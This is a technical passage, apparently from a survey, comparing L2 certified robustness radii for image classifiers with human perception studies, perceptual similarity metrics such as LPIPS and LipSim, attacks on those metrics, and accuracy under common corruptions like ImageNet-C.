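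Laidlaw and colleagues made every perturbation against a network hardened against that same attack. Such perturbations tend to contain recognisable structure, such as traces of another animal, while those made against ordinary networks look more like noise. The two kinds may differ in visibility at equal norm, but the study did not test L2 attacks on ordinary or smoothed networks.

The percentages are also averages over photographs. A perceptibility of 12% could mean that roughly one person in eight notices the change in every photograph, or that everyone notices it in one photograph out of eight. A certified radius, however, applies to a single image. Noise on a clear sky is easier to see than the same noise on foliage, so no single norm can mark the limit of visibility for every image.

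### Equal norms, unequal visibility

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested which distance measures agree with the observers. They correlated each attack's perceptibility with the average distance between its original and altered images. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image network, had the highest correlation, 0.94. The L2 norm correlated less well than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network.

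The figure of 0.94 compares averages over whole sets of attacked images, which smooths out differences between individual photographs, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict equally well whether a person will notice a given change. PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS limits, but at the medium size observers noticed LPA three times as often (27% against 9%). Part of this gap may be because one attack uses more of its allowance than the other.

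The weakness of the L2 norm is clearest when different kinds of attack are compared. Laidlaw and colleagues measured attacks of similar perceptibility and found that the L2 norms varied widely from one kind to another, while the LPIPS distances were close together. They conclude that training a network against an L2 limit that includes all of the attacks would require "a huge training bound" and ruin its performance. Perceptibility was only roughly equal across these attacks, ranging from 11% to 42% at the medium size, but the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact match.

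Their network trained against L2 attacks of norm 4.71 kept 41.0% accuracy against such attacks but only 22.8% against StAdv, which moves pixels slightly. It classified just 12.3% of images correctly under all five older attacks in the table. This experiment tested training and did not directly test certificates, but a certificate stated in the L2 norm also does not cover small movements and recolourings whose norms exceed R.

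In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small Lp-norm difference between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

To show that a small L2 distance is not necessary for two images to look alike, the paper uses two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. The altered images still look much like the originals, but the L2 norms of the changes are at least 15.8, out of a possible maximum of 55.4. The same change per pixel value on a 224 × 224 image would have a norm of about 111. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so slightly rotating and shifting a picture can produce nearly as large an L2 change as replacing it with a different one.

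To test sufficiency, they ran an experiment with separate groups of people, who chose one of ten labels for each image. The L2 study used versions of the same 100 CIFAR-10 photographs for every group, and each person labelled 25 images. One group saw the originals, and the other two saw attacked copies at a norm of exactly 6. For one set of copies, the search for an attack started from an image with high structural similarity to the original. For the other set it started from an image with low structural similarity. (The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.)

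People labelled 93% of the originals correctly, 89% of the first set of copies and 57% of the second. The difference between 93% and 89% was not statistically significant. People's confidence in their answers also fell on the second set, from 4.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The changes in all of the copies had the same L2 norm, so the fall from 89% to 57% must come from how the changes were arranged.

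Studies with other norms gave similar results. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.1, accuracy was 91% on originals, 79% on copies made to look similar and 36% on copies made to look different. In a third study, a member of the team edited handwritten digits by hand, changing an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels (4.5%). People then named the original digit only 3% of the time. When an automatic attack changed a similar number of pixels without aiming to mislead people, they still named the original digit 97% of the time.

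These results show that no Lp norm measures similarity in general, but they do not show that certified radii are too large. A norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image changes pixel values by about 28 levels on average, compared with about 2 levels for R = 3 on ImageNet. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower threshold might be sufficient for similarity. They also measured whether people gave the same label, a much looser standard than whether people could see a difference. SSIM did not solve the problem either, since it gave 0.89 out of 1 to pictures of two different animals and 0.77 to a picture and its noisy copy.

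### The norm at which people see a different object

A certified radius can also be too large. If a small change turns a picture of a dog into one that people agree shows a cat, the classifier should change its answer. A certificate that reaches past that point would guarantee a mistake. The norm at which people change their answer therefore limits how large a useful radius can be.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, looked for such changes in 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs. An algorithm used a neural network to guide changes to each photograph, within a set L2 limit, until the network no longer gave the original category. Then 119 people on Mechanical Turk saw altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. These are broader than ImageNet's own classes, many of which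 most people could not name.

Perturbations guided by an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but those guided by a network adversarially trained with L2 perturbations of norm 3 were much more effective. At a norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

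As a check, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a random picture from the target category, up to the same limit. Answers stayed at the baseline rate. This is unsurprising, since a change of norm 30 covers less than a quarter of the usual distance to another photograph. Changes made using the hardened network could suggest a different animal at a much smaller norm than blending would need.

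People typically needed about twice the norm to reach the same level of disruption as hardened networks of the same family. Gaziv and colleagues also rank the guides by the smallest limit at which people choose the target at least 10% of the time, and the best guide scores 9. If that is an L2 norm, it is three times the largest radius usually certified. But the unit is uncertain, because two other scores, 47 and 196, lie outside the range of 0 to 30 over which they calculated the ranking.

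Random noise has much less effect than a carefully chosen perturbation of the same norm. Random perturbations start to impair recognition at a norm of about 30, according to the supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. The Gaussian noise used in smoothing has a much larger norm, about 97 at σ = 0.25 and 388 at σ = 1, so the base classifier has to recognise objects through noise that would cause people to make mistakes at a brief glance.

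Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for weaker effects at smaller norms. They showed people two attacked versions of one photograph with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, neither version showed a cat, but one was perturbed to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When each pixel value could change by at most two levels, people chose the version perturbed towards the class in question 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

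A two-level change to every value is just outside a certificate with R = 3. A perturbation of that size has a small but measurable influence on people's answers when the question gives them no other basis for choosing, but it doesn't make them see a different object. People made relatively few errors even with a limit of 16 levels when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name what a single image showed.

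Experiments in which people must choose from a short list call for caution. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and the answers on offer. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' results answer part of this objection, because people chose differently from the same pair of images when asked about cats than when asked about trucks. Gaziv and colleagues could steer one photograph towards any of eight other categories, which is hard to explain by guessing alone. Still, 60% agreement with a target on a nine-item list does not mean that 60% of people would have named that animal unprompted.

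To make the experiments comparable, the next table converts each norm to its equivalent for a 224 × 224 image with the same change per pixel value. The conversion for Laidlaw and colleagues uses an assumed size of 224 × 224 because they do not state their image size.

| L2 norm | RMS change | Experiment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.0 | 2 levels | Veerabadran and colleagues, choice between two versions | 52% choose as the networks do |
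| 4.7 | 3.1 levels | Laidlaw and colleagues, L2 attack | 12% called different |
| 9.4 | 6.2 levels | Laidlaw and colleagues, L2 attack | 51% called different |
| Up to 24 | 16 levels | Veerabadran and colleagues, naming the object | Few errors |
| 30 | 20 levels | Gaziv and colleagues, hardened guide | About 90% leave the original category |
| 42 | 28 levels | Sharif and colleagues, high-similarity start | 89% correct, 93% on originals |
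| 42 | 28 levels | Sharif and colleagues, low-similarity start | 57% correct |

People coped better with some perturbations at norm 42 than with others at norm 30, so the rows are not ordered by damage. The limit on a useful radius depends on the most effective perturbation at each norm, and the search by Gaziv and colleagues comes closest to finding it. They stress that their networks are imperfect models of human vision and may miss changes that would work at smaller norms. For most photographs of this kind, the limit is therefore 30 or less.

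The largest possible certified radius may be much smaller if the classifier must also label the altered image correctly. Suppose people see a dog in one image and a cat in another, and the L2 distance between the images is 30. If a smoothed classifier labels both correctly, their certified regions cannot overlap, because any image in the overlap would need both labels. The two radii can therefore add up to at most 30, so at least one must be 15 or smaller. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) deals with classifiers that keep their label when it should change, and Gaziv and colleagues cite it as a special case in which people are sensitive to small-norm changes.

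Current certified radii for ordinary photographs are far below this limit. With 100,000 noisy copies, a radius of 15 would require a σ of at least 3.9, and the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues already misclassifies most images at σ = 1. Increasing the radii up to the limit would cover more of the attacks that people overlook, without requiring the classifier to keep the same label when the object really changes.

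The limit is lower when the correct label depends on a small detail. Turning one breed of dog into a similar breed presumably takes a smaller change than turning a dog into a crab. In a street scene, a distant traffic light might occupy only four pixels. Changing those pixels from pure red to pure green produces a difference with an L2 norm of √8, or about 2.83, so a classifier that labels the light correctly whether it is red or green cannot have a certified radius of 3 on that image.

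## Perceptual distance metrics and certificates stated in them

The L2 norm compares two images one pixel value at a time. Perceptual distance metrics compare local patterns instead, and are designed to give small distances to images that look alike. A certificate stated in such a metric would ideally cover every change that looks small, including the slight shifts and blurs that an L2 certificate leaves out.

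### How SSIM compares two images

Wang and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index, SSIM, in 2004. It slides a small window over both images and computes three things at each position: the mean brightness μ of each image, the variance σ² of each image, and the covariance σ_xy between them. The score for the window is

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)/(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁) × (2σ_xy + C₂)/(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

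The first factor falls when the two windows differ in brightness, and the second falls when they differ in contrast or their patterns do not line up. The constants prevent division by values near zero, and on the [0, 1] scale they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

The table applies the formula to four changes to an 8 × 8 patch of a photograph, weighting all pixels equally. The patch has vertical grey stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.01.

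| Change to the striped patch | L2 norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 brighter | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Light stripes 0.1 lighter, dark stripes 0.1 darker | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Stripes merged into flat grey | 1.39 | 0.08 |
| Stripes moved sideways by one pixel | 2.77 | −0.91 |

The first three changes have the same L2 norm and the same L∞ norm, yet their SSIM scores range from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most people would agree that erasing the stripes matters more than brightening them. The last row shows a weakness of SSIM. The moved stripes look just like the originals, but they get the worst score because light now falls where dark was.

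### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS runs both images through an image-recognition network, usually AlexNet or VGG, and compares the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, the activations form a list of numbers, one for each feature. LPIPS first divides each list by its Euclidean length. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling both activations to (6, 8) still gives (0.6, 0.8), so the distance at that position is zero. Swapping them to (4, 3) gives (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away.

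The second step adjusts for the size of each layer, and the third takes an L2 distance over everything:

d(x, y) = √( Σ_l (1/(H_l W_l)) Σ_h,w ‖a_l,h,w(x) − a_l,h,w(y)‖² )

Here a_l,h,w is the normalised list at position (h, w) of layer l, which has H_l × W_l positions. The first layer of AlexNet has 55 × 55 positions for a 224 × 224 image. If only that layer changed, a difference of 0.28 at every position would give a distance of 0.28, while the same difference at only one position would give 0.28/55, or about 0.005.

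The original LPIPS of Zhang and colleagues (2018) also weights each feature to fit people's judgements and leaves out the square root. LPIPS values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same network and the same version of the formula.

LPIPS and the L2 norm differ most on shifts and blurs. Suppose a sharp vertical edge runs the full height of a 224 × 224 photograph, with pixel values of 0.2 to its left and 0.8 to its right. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels by 0.6 in all three channels, for an L2 norm of 0.6 × √672, or 15.6. Blurring the edge by averaging each pixel with its two horizontal neighbours changes two columns by 0.2, for a norm of 7.3. Both norms are well above a certified radius of 3, and a real photograph contains many edges. But the LPIPS network's edge detectors respond over a range of positions, and its pooling layers keep only the strongest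 response in each neighbourhood, so most activations change little.

### LPIPS values for an attack and two harmless edits

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 so that the model's confidence changed but its answer stayed the same. They measured both the attacked images and images with two ordinary edits using LPIPS (AlexNet) and SSIM.

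| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Crop by two pixels and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack is about as large as the crop and eleven times as large as the compression when measured by LPIPS. The crop is by far the largest change under SSIM, as expected from the striped patch. The LPIPS figure for the attack is an average, and individual images reached 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a minority of the attacked images look different on close inspection.

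Within an L∞ limit of 8/255, a perturbation's L2 norm can reach 12.2 at 224 × 224 pixels and 30.1 at 640 × 480. The attack changed at least one pixel value by nearly the full limit in almost every image, but that doesn't show how much the average pixel value changed.

### Why neither kind of certificate implies the other

Turning an L2 certificate of radius R into an LPIPS certificate requires a distance t such that every image within LPIPS distance t of the original is also within L2 distance R of it. The label would then be constant over the whole LPIPS region. No useful t meets this condition, because shifts and blurs can be small in LPIPS but large in L2. For example, a region with t = 0.08 includes the typical two-pixel crop, which moves edges near the border of the picture by up to two pixels. Moving a single long edge by one pixel can already produce an L2 change of 15.6. A t small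 enough to exclude all such images would cover very little.

Conversely, a certificate stated in ordinary LPIPS distance doesn't cover all small pixel changes. An attacker can compute faint patterns that greatly change the LPIPS network's activations, just as with a classifier, so a small pixel change can have a large LPIPS distance and fall outside the certificate.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on sets of three images, each made up of a reference and two distorted copies. They used 12,227 sets in which everyone asked had chosen the same copy as more similar to the reference. They then altered the copy that the metric scored as closer until the metric scored the other one as closer. Their main attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 3.8 levels.

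The table shows how often the attack succeeded on sets where the metric agreed with people before the attack, and the average RMS change in the successful attacks. The 64 × 64 images come from the main test and the 256 × 256 images from a second dataset. DISTS is another network-based metric, designed to tolerate small differences in texture.

| Metric | Reversed, 64 × 64 | RMS change | Reversed, 256 × 256 | RMS change |
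|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 1.9 levels | 6% | 2.0 levels |
| SSIM | 54% | 1.8 levels | 37% | 2.1 levels |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 1.3 levels | 73% | 1.5 levels |
| DISTS | 21% | 2.6 levels | 4% | 2.3 levels |

An RMS change of 1.5 levels has an L2 norm of 2.3 on a 224 × 224 image, so these attacks are about the size of the perturbations that smoothing certifies on ImageNet. Ghildyal and Liu relied only on their own inspection of the images to check that the changes were hard to see. However, observers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study missed most L2 attacks twice that size.

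Moving an image by two levels can change its L2 distance to the reference by at most two levels, so the reversals in the L2 row occur only when the two copies were almost equally far from the reference. Some LPIPS reversals presumably also involve nearly equal distances. But on the larger images LPIPS rankings reversed twelve times as often as L2 rankings, and on the small images the two LPIPS distances differed by 0.169 on average before the attack. Many of the attacks therefore probably changed LPIPS by more than the 0.074 caused by a two-pixel crop.

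Changing one pixel of a 64 × 64 image was enough to reverse LPIPS's ranking of the two copies in 82% of sets, compared with 43% for L2 and 18% for SSIM. Ghildyal and Liu also ran their main attack in reverse, making the less similar copy appear closer to the reference, and succeeded in 60% of sets with an RMS change of about 1.3 levels. An attacker can therefore lower an LPIPS distance as well as raise it, so an LPIPS limit may also let through changes that people would see.

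Attacks succeed less often against a metric that the attacker cannot inspect. On the second dataset, attacks computed against the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed the VGG version's result in 11% of sets and the results of most other metrics in less than 5%.

Adversarial training makes perceptual metrics harder to attack but does not certify their robustness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that a metric using ordinary CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, had an average score of 0.0% under attack. A metric using adversarially trained CLIP scored 29.2% under L∞ attacks and 27.0% under L2 attacks, while an adversarially trained LPIPS scored 7.0% and 12.3%, respectively.

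### Metrics with a Lipschitz bound

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves farther than its input: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ for every image x and every change δ. A network has this property if none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs. Certifying such a network requires no sampling. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks because they give a certificate from a single run, with the least computation currently known.

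In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a perceptual metric this way. They started from DreamSim, a metric that uses three large networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate these embeddings on ImageNet, scaled its outputs to length 1, and then fine-tuned it on people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a reference.

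They first show that changing one image by δ changes its LipSim distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖. With unit-length embeddings, the change in distance is the inner product of f(x + δ) − f(x) with the other image's embedding. The first vector has length at most ‖δ‖ and the second has length 1, so the product cannot exceed ‖δ‖.

For the distance between an image and its altered copy, the same assumptions give a tighter limit of ‖δ‖²/2, because one minus the cosine is half the squared distance between two unit vectors. The limit is 0.5 at a norm of 1. At a norm of 2 it reaches 2, the largest possible distance, so it rules nothing out. Attacks of norm 1 on 500 ImageNet photographs raised DreamSim's distance from 0 to about 0.6 on average, while the same kind of attack left LipSim's distances close to zero, far below the proven limit.

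The second result gives a certified radius for the choice between two variations of a reference image. The radius is

R = M/‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

where M is the difference between the reference's distances to the two variations, and x₀ and x₁ are the variations themselves. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.40 and the embeddings of the variations are 0.7 apart, the radius is 0.1/0.7, or 0.14. No change to the reference smaller than this can reverse the choice. The variations themselves must stay fixed.

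The next table gives the share of choices that agree with people. The two middle columns show that share after an attack, and the last column shows the share that Ghazanfari and colleagues could prove for the LipSim version with the same score on unaltered images.

| L2 norm of the change | DreamSim, attacked | LipSim, attacked | LipSim, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 0.14 | – | – | 62.9% |
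| 0.28 | – | – | 35.4% |
| 0.42 | – | – | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% | – |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% | – |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% | – |
| 3 | 0.9% | 61.8% | – |

Training with a larger safety margin raised the proved share at a radius of 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered the score on unaltered images to 82.9%. On a second dataset, which LipSim had not been trained on, the same setting gave proved shares of 31.2%, 15.1% and 6.8% at the three radii.

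These radii are small compared with the 0.5 to 3 certified for ImageNet classifiers. If the images are 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 0.42 is slightly less than the error from rounding pixel values to 8 bits. The attacks suggest that LipSim is much more robust than has been proved, though a stronger attack might narrow the gap. DreamSim agrees with people more often than LipSim does on unaltered images, but almost never after an attack of norm 2. Using DreamSim to decide whether an attack is perceptible would be unsafe if the attacker can also target the metric.

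The proof shows only that LipSim's choice stays constant, whether or not people agree with it. The shares in the table also depend on LipSim's agreement with people, who made their choices on unaltered images. Their having seen unaltered images matters little at a norm of 0.42, because the altered reference looks the same as the original.

### Smoothing a metric

Smoothing can also make a perceptual metric more robust. In 2021, Kumar and Goldstein proposed center smoothing, which replaces a network's output with the centre of a ball that contains at least half of its outputs on noisy copies of the input. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two points never exceeds the distance through a third. Squared distances, as in the original LPIPS, can violate this. On a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going through 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2.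 Ghazanfari and colleagues write that the proof then has to use an approximate version of the inequality, which makes the bound excessively loose.

*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to a network's features instead of to the image. The paper tests this method on networks that rate image quality, including LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim. The method keeps the original network fixed, reduces its features to 512 numbers, and trains a new scoring stage on top. The final score is the median score over 2,000 noisy copies of the features. If the features move by at most one standard deviation of the noise, the median provably stays between roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy scores.

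This guarantee is stated in feature distance. To convert it into an L2 radius for the image, Shumitskaya and colleagues divide the noise level by the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small pixel change, measured at the original image. That factor can be higher elsewhere within the radius. Their theorem avoids this problem by replacing the network with its linear approximation, so the pixel radius is an estimate, for much the same reason as in the Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues. A bound on the amplification over the whole region would fix this, and a Lipschitz network provides one.

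*Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses smoothing to protect perceptual hashes, which are short codes for recognising copies of known pictures. The registered picture stays fixed and the attacker may alter only the submitted copy. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies with "match" and "non-match" as the two labels, so no change smaller than the certified radius can turn a match into a non-match. The certificate does not show that the original match was correct, and it does not cover evasion by cropping unless the resulting change has a very small norm.

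### What a perceptual certificate for a classifier would need

LipSim, FS-IQA and the hash certificate all concern the output of a metric and express the permitted change to the image in the L2 norm. The same tools could in principle certify a classifier in a perceptual distance. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz embedding like LipSim's feeds a second stage that assigns the label, and this stage is smoothed with Gaussian noise added to the embedding. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues would then guarantee the same label for every image whose embedding lies within some distance r of the original's. These images would include every one made by a pixel change with an L2 norm below r, because the embedding cannot move farther than the pixels do. They would also include any shifted or blurred copy whose embedding is within r of the original's, however large the L2 norm of the change.

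The guarantee for pixel changes would be modest. Unit-length embeddings are at most 2 apart, so two images with different labels cannot both have an r above 1. The guarantee for visible changes would depend on how closely distances in the embedding match human judgments of similarity. A close match on average would not be enough, because an attacker could search for a picture that looks unchanged but has a distant embedding, and the certificate would not cover it.

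The opposite error would be worse. If the embedding barely changed when a distant traffic light turned from red to green, the certificate could guarantee the same label for both pictures, and that label would be wrong for one of them.

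## Common corruptions: norms far beyond the radius and what happens there

Many of the changes that degrade photographs in practice, such as poor focus, fog and heavy compression, involve no attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. The others are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and an elastic distortion that stretches small regions. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph.

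Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network by its error rate on each corruption as a percentage of AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs averages 76.7%, with its best score on brightness (57%) and its worst on frosted-glass blur (89%). These scores measure average-case performance, because the corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular network. A certificate covers the worst case within a small distance, and good corruption scores don't imply good certificates, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence made networks much more stable under common perturbations even though attackers had already bypassed it.

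### How large the corruptions are

Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in d dimensions has an L2 norm of about s√d. The usual settings for ImageNet-C run from s = 0.08 at the lowest severity to 0.38 at the highest. The copy that TensorFlow distributes has colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the norms are about 31 and 147. Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 reduces the larger norm to between 104 and 123, depending on the photograph's brightness. Even at the lowest severity, the norm is about ten times a certified radius of 3.

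Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, list the L2 sizes of the other corruptions at the highest severity for a single photograph of a lionfish. They multiplied the sizes by a constant they do not state, so strictly only the ratios are usable. But the values look like RMS changes on the [0, 1] scale. Gaussian noise is listed at 0.28, which is about the RMS change that remains after clipping noise with a standard deviation of 0.38. Changing the photograph into a picture of another class is listed at 0.40, which would be a norm of 155, close to the usual distance of 130 between unrelated photographs. The table converts the values on the assumption that they are RMS changes.

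| Corruption, highest severity | Estimated L2 norm | Multiple of R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 23 | 8 |
| Defocus blur | 31 | 10 |
| Contrast | 62 | 21 |
| Fog | 85 | 28 |
| Brightness | 101 | 34 |
| Gaussian noise | 109 | 36 |
| Snow | 147 | 49 |

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports direct measurements of the average norm for every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, the version with 32 × 32 images. The last column of the next table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network, averaged over the five severities.

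| Corruption, CIFAR-10-C | Norm, lowest severity | Norm, highest severity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 83.8% |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 | 79.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 | 47.1% |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 | 76.4% |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 88.5% |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 93.3% |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 | 84.4% |

Multiplying these norms by seven gives the norms that the same changes per pixel value would have on a 224 × 224 image. The mildest defocus blur then has a norm of 3.0, about equal to the largest radius usually reported. The next smallest of the 75 average norms rises from 1.06 to 7.4, so certificates at R = 3 would cover almost none of this benchmark. The CIFAR-10 version is also milder than ImageNet-C, since its strongest Gaussian noise changes pixel values only about a third as much.

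The norm is also a poor predictor of how much a corruption hurts accuracy. Brightness changes have some of the largest norms but barely affect the network, while noise with less than half the norm makes it misclassify more than half of the images. For elastic distortion, the norm falls as severity rises.

### Why large random noise can be harmless

Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies at distance r from a photograph. An attacker needs a perturbation of norm r, aimed straight at the boundary. Random noise spreads over 150,528 directions, and only the part that points at the boundary can carry the photograph across. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The noise therefore changes the label with probability

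Φ(−r/s)

If the boundary is at a distance of r = 0.5, noise with s = 0.08 gives r/s = 6.25 and crosses the boundary with a probability of about two in ten billion, even though the noise's norm is 62 times r. Noise with s = 0.38 gives r/s = 1.32 and crosses with a probability of 9.4%. If the boundary were at a distance of 3, even the stronger noise would practically never cross it.

The formula also works in reverse. If a network mislabels 9.4% of noisy copies at s = 0.38, and the boundary is flat, then a well-aimed perturbation of norm 0.5 is enough to fool it. Ford and colleagues made this connection in 2019. As Kireev and colleagues describe it, any non-zero error rate under Gaussian noise implies that small adversarial perturbations exist, so robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations should improve together.

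Without the assumption of a flat boundary, the mathematics limits how far the noisy copies are from an error, but doesn't directly limit how far the clean photograph is from one. If 1% of the copies at s = 0.38 are mislabelled, at least half of all copies lie within 0.38 × 2.33, or 0.88, of some image that the network gets wrong. The clean photograph could in principle be much farther from any error, for example if all the errors lay on a distant shell around it.

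The formula is for random directions, so it does not apply to blur or fog. A perturbation of norm 85 in a random direction would typically move the photograph only about 0.22 towards a given boundary (85 divided by 388). Fog of the same norm removes the contrasts a network uses to recognise objects, and could move the photograph much farther towards an error.

### What the votes show about noise

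For Gaussian noise, the certification procedure provides better evidence of robustness than the radius does. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies lie at an L2 distance of about 194 from the photograph, farther than any noise in ImageNet-C. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the right label, the base classifier is wrong on about 1% of copies at that noise level. This is a direct measurement for that photograph and that σ, with a confidence bound, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

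A noisy camera presents a slightly different problem. The photograph arrives with noise of standard deviation s, and the smoothed classifier adds its own noise on top. Independent noise adds in variance, so the base classifier sees noise of standard deviation

√(σ² + s²)

With σ = 0.5, the mildest ImageNet-C noise raises the standard deviation of the total noise in the base classifier's input from 0.5 to 0.506, which should make almost no difference. The strongest raises it to 0.63. With σ = 0.25, the strongest noise raises it to 0.45, nearly double the level the base classifier was trained to handle.

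The original votes give no guarantee at the higher level. The norm is very close to 194 for noise at 0.5 and 244 for noise at 0.63, so a network could classify every image correctly at one level and still fail completely at the other. Real networks show a milder version of this problem, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and its loss (the training measure of error) was lowest just below that level and higher on both cleaner and noisier images.

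The effect was stronger on ImageNet-100. Networks trained only on noisy images averaged at best 46.7% accuracy on corrupted photographs, at the smallest noise level tried (0.001), compared with 47.5% for ordinary training. Training on an equal mix of clean and noisy images raised the average to 55.2%, partly because the test includes noise. Cohen and colleagues also trained their base classifiers at a single noise level. This does no harm on clean photographs, because smoothing adds the same amount of noise as in training, but a photograph that is already noisy ends up with more noise than the classifiers were trained on.

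### Does small-radius robustness carry over to corruptions?

Kireev and colleagues tested this by adversarially training networks to resist small L2 perturbations. They tried several training radii and kept the one with the best accuracy on corrupted images. The networks have no certificates, so the results are only indirect evidence about smoothed classifiers, but they show how networks trained against small L2 perturbations perform under large natural ones.

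On CIFAR-10-C, L2 adversarial training raised average accuracy from 74.6% to 83.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.1% to 93.6%. A radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger radii were worse. Most of the corruptions have norms between 2 and 10, so robustness in a very small ball helped against changes dozens of times larger, as expected from the link between noise and nearby boundaries.

| Training radius, CIFAR-10 | Average, 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
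|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

A radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows about the same change per pixel value as 3.5 on ImageNet. At that radius, the network lost 27 percentage points on fog and 26 on contrast. At a radius of 1, it was worse on average than a network with no adversarial training.

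The benefit almost disappeared on larger images, with average accuracy on ImageNet-100-C rising only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Some of that 0.9-point gain could be chance variation between training runs. The network trained against L2 attacks was slightly worse at the two lowest severities and better at the three highest, by 2.5 points at the top one (27.9% versus 25.4%). The best radius was below 0.2, smaller than the certified radii usually reported.

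Methods aimed directly at corruptions did much better. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of simple image edits, reached 59.3% on the same test when combined with a loss term that rewards consistent answers, and its accuracy on clean images also rose. When the main concern is bad weather or cheap cameras, such methods are therefore a better starting point than a larger L2 radius.

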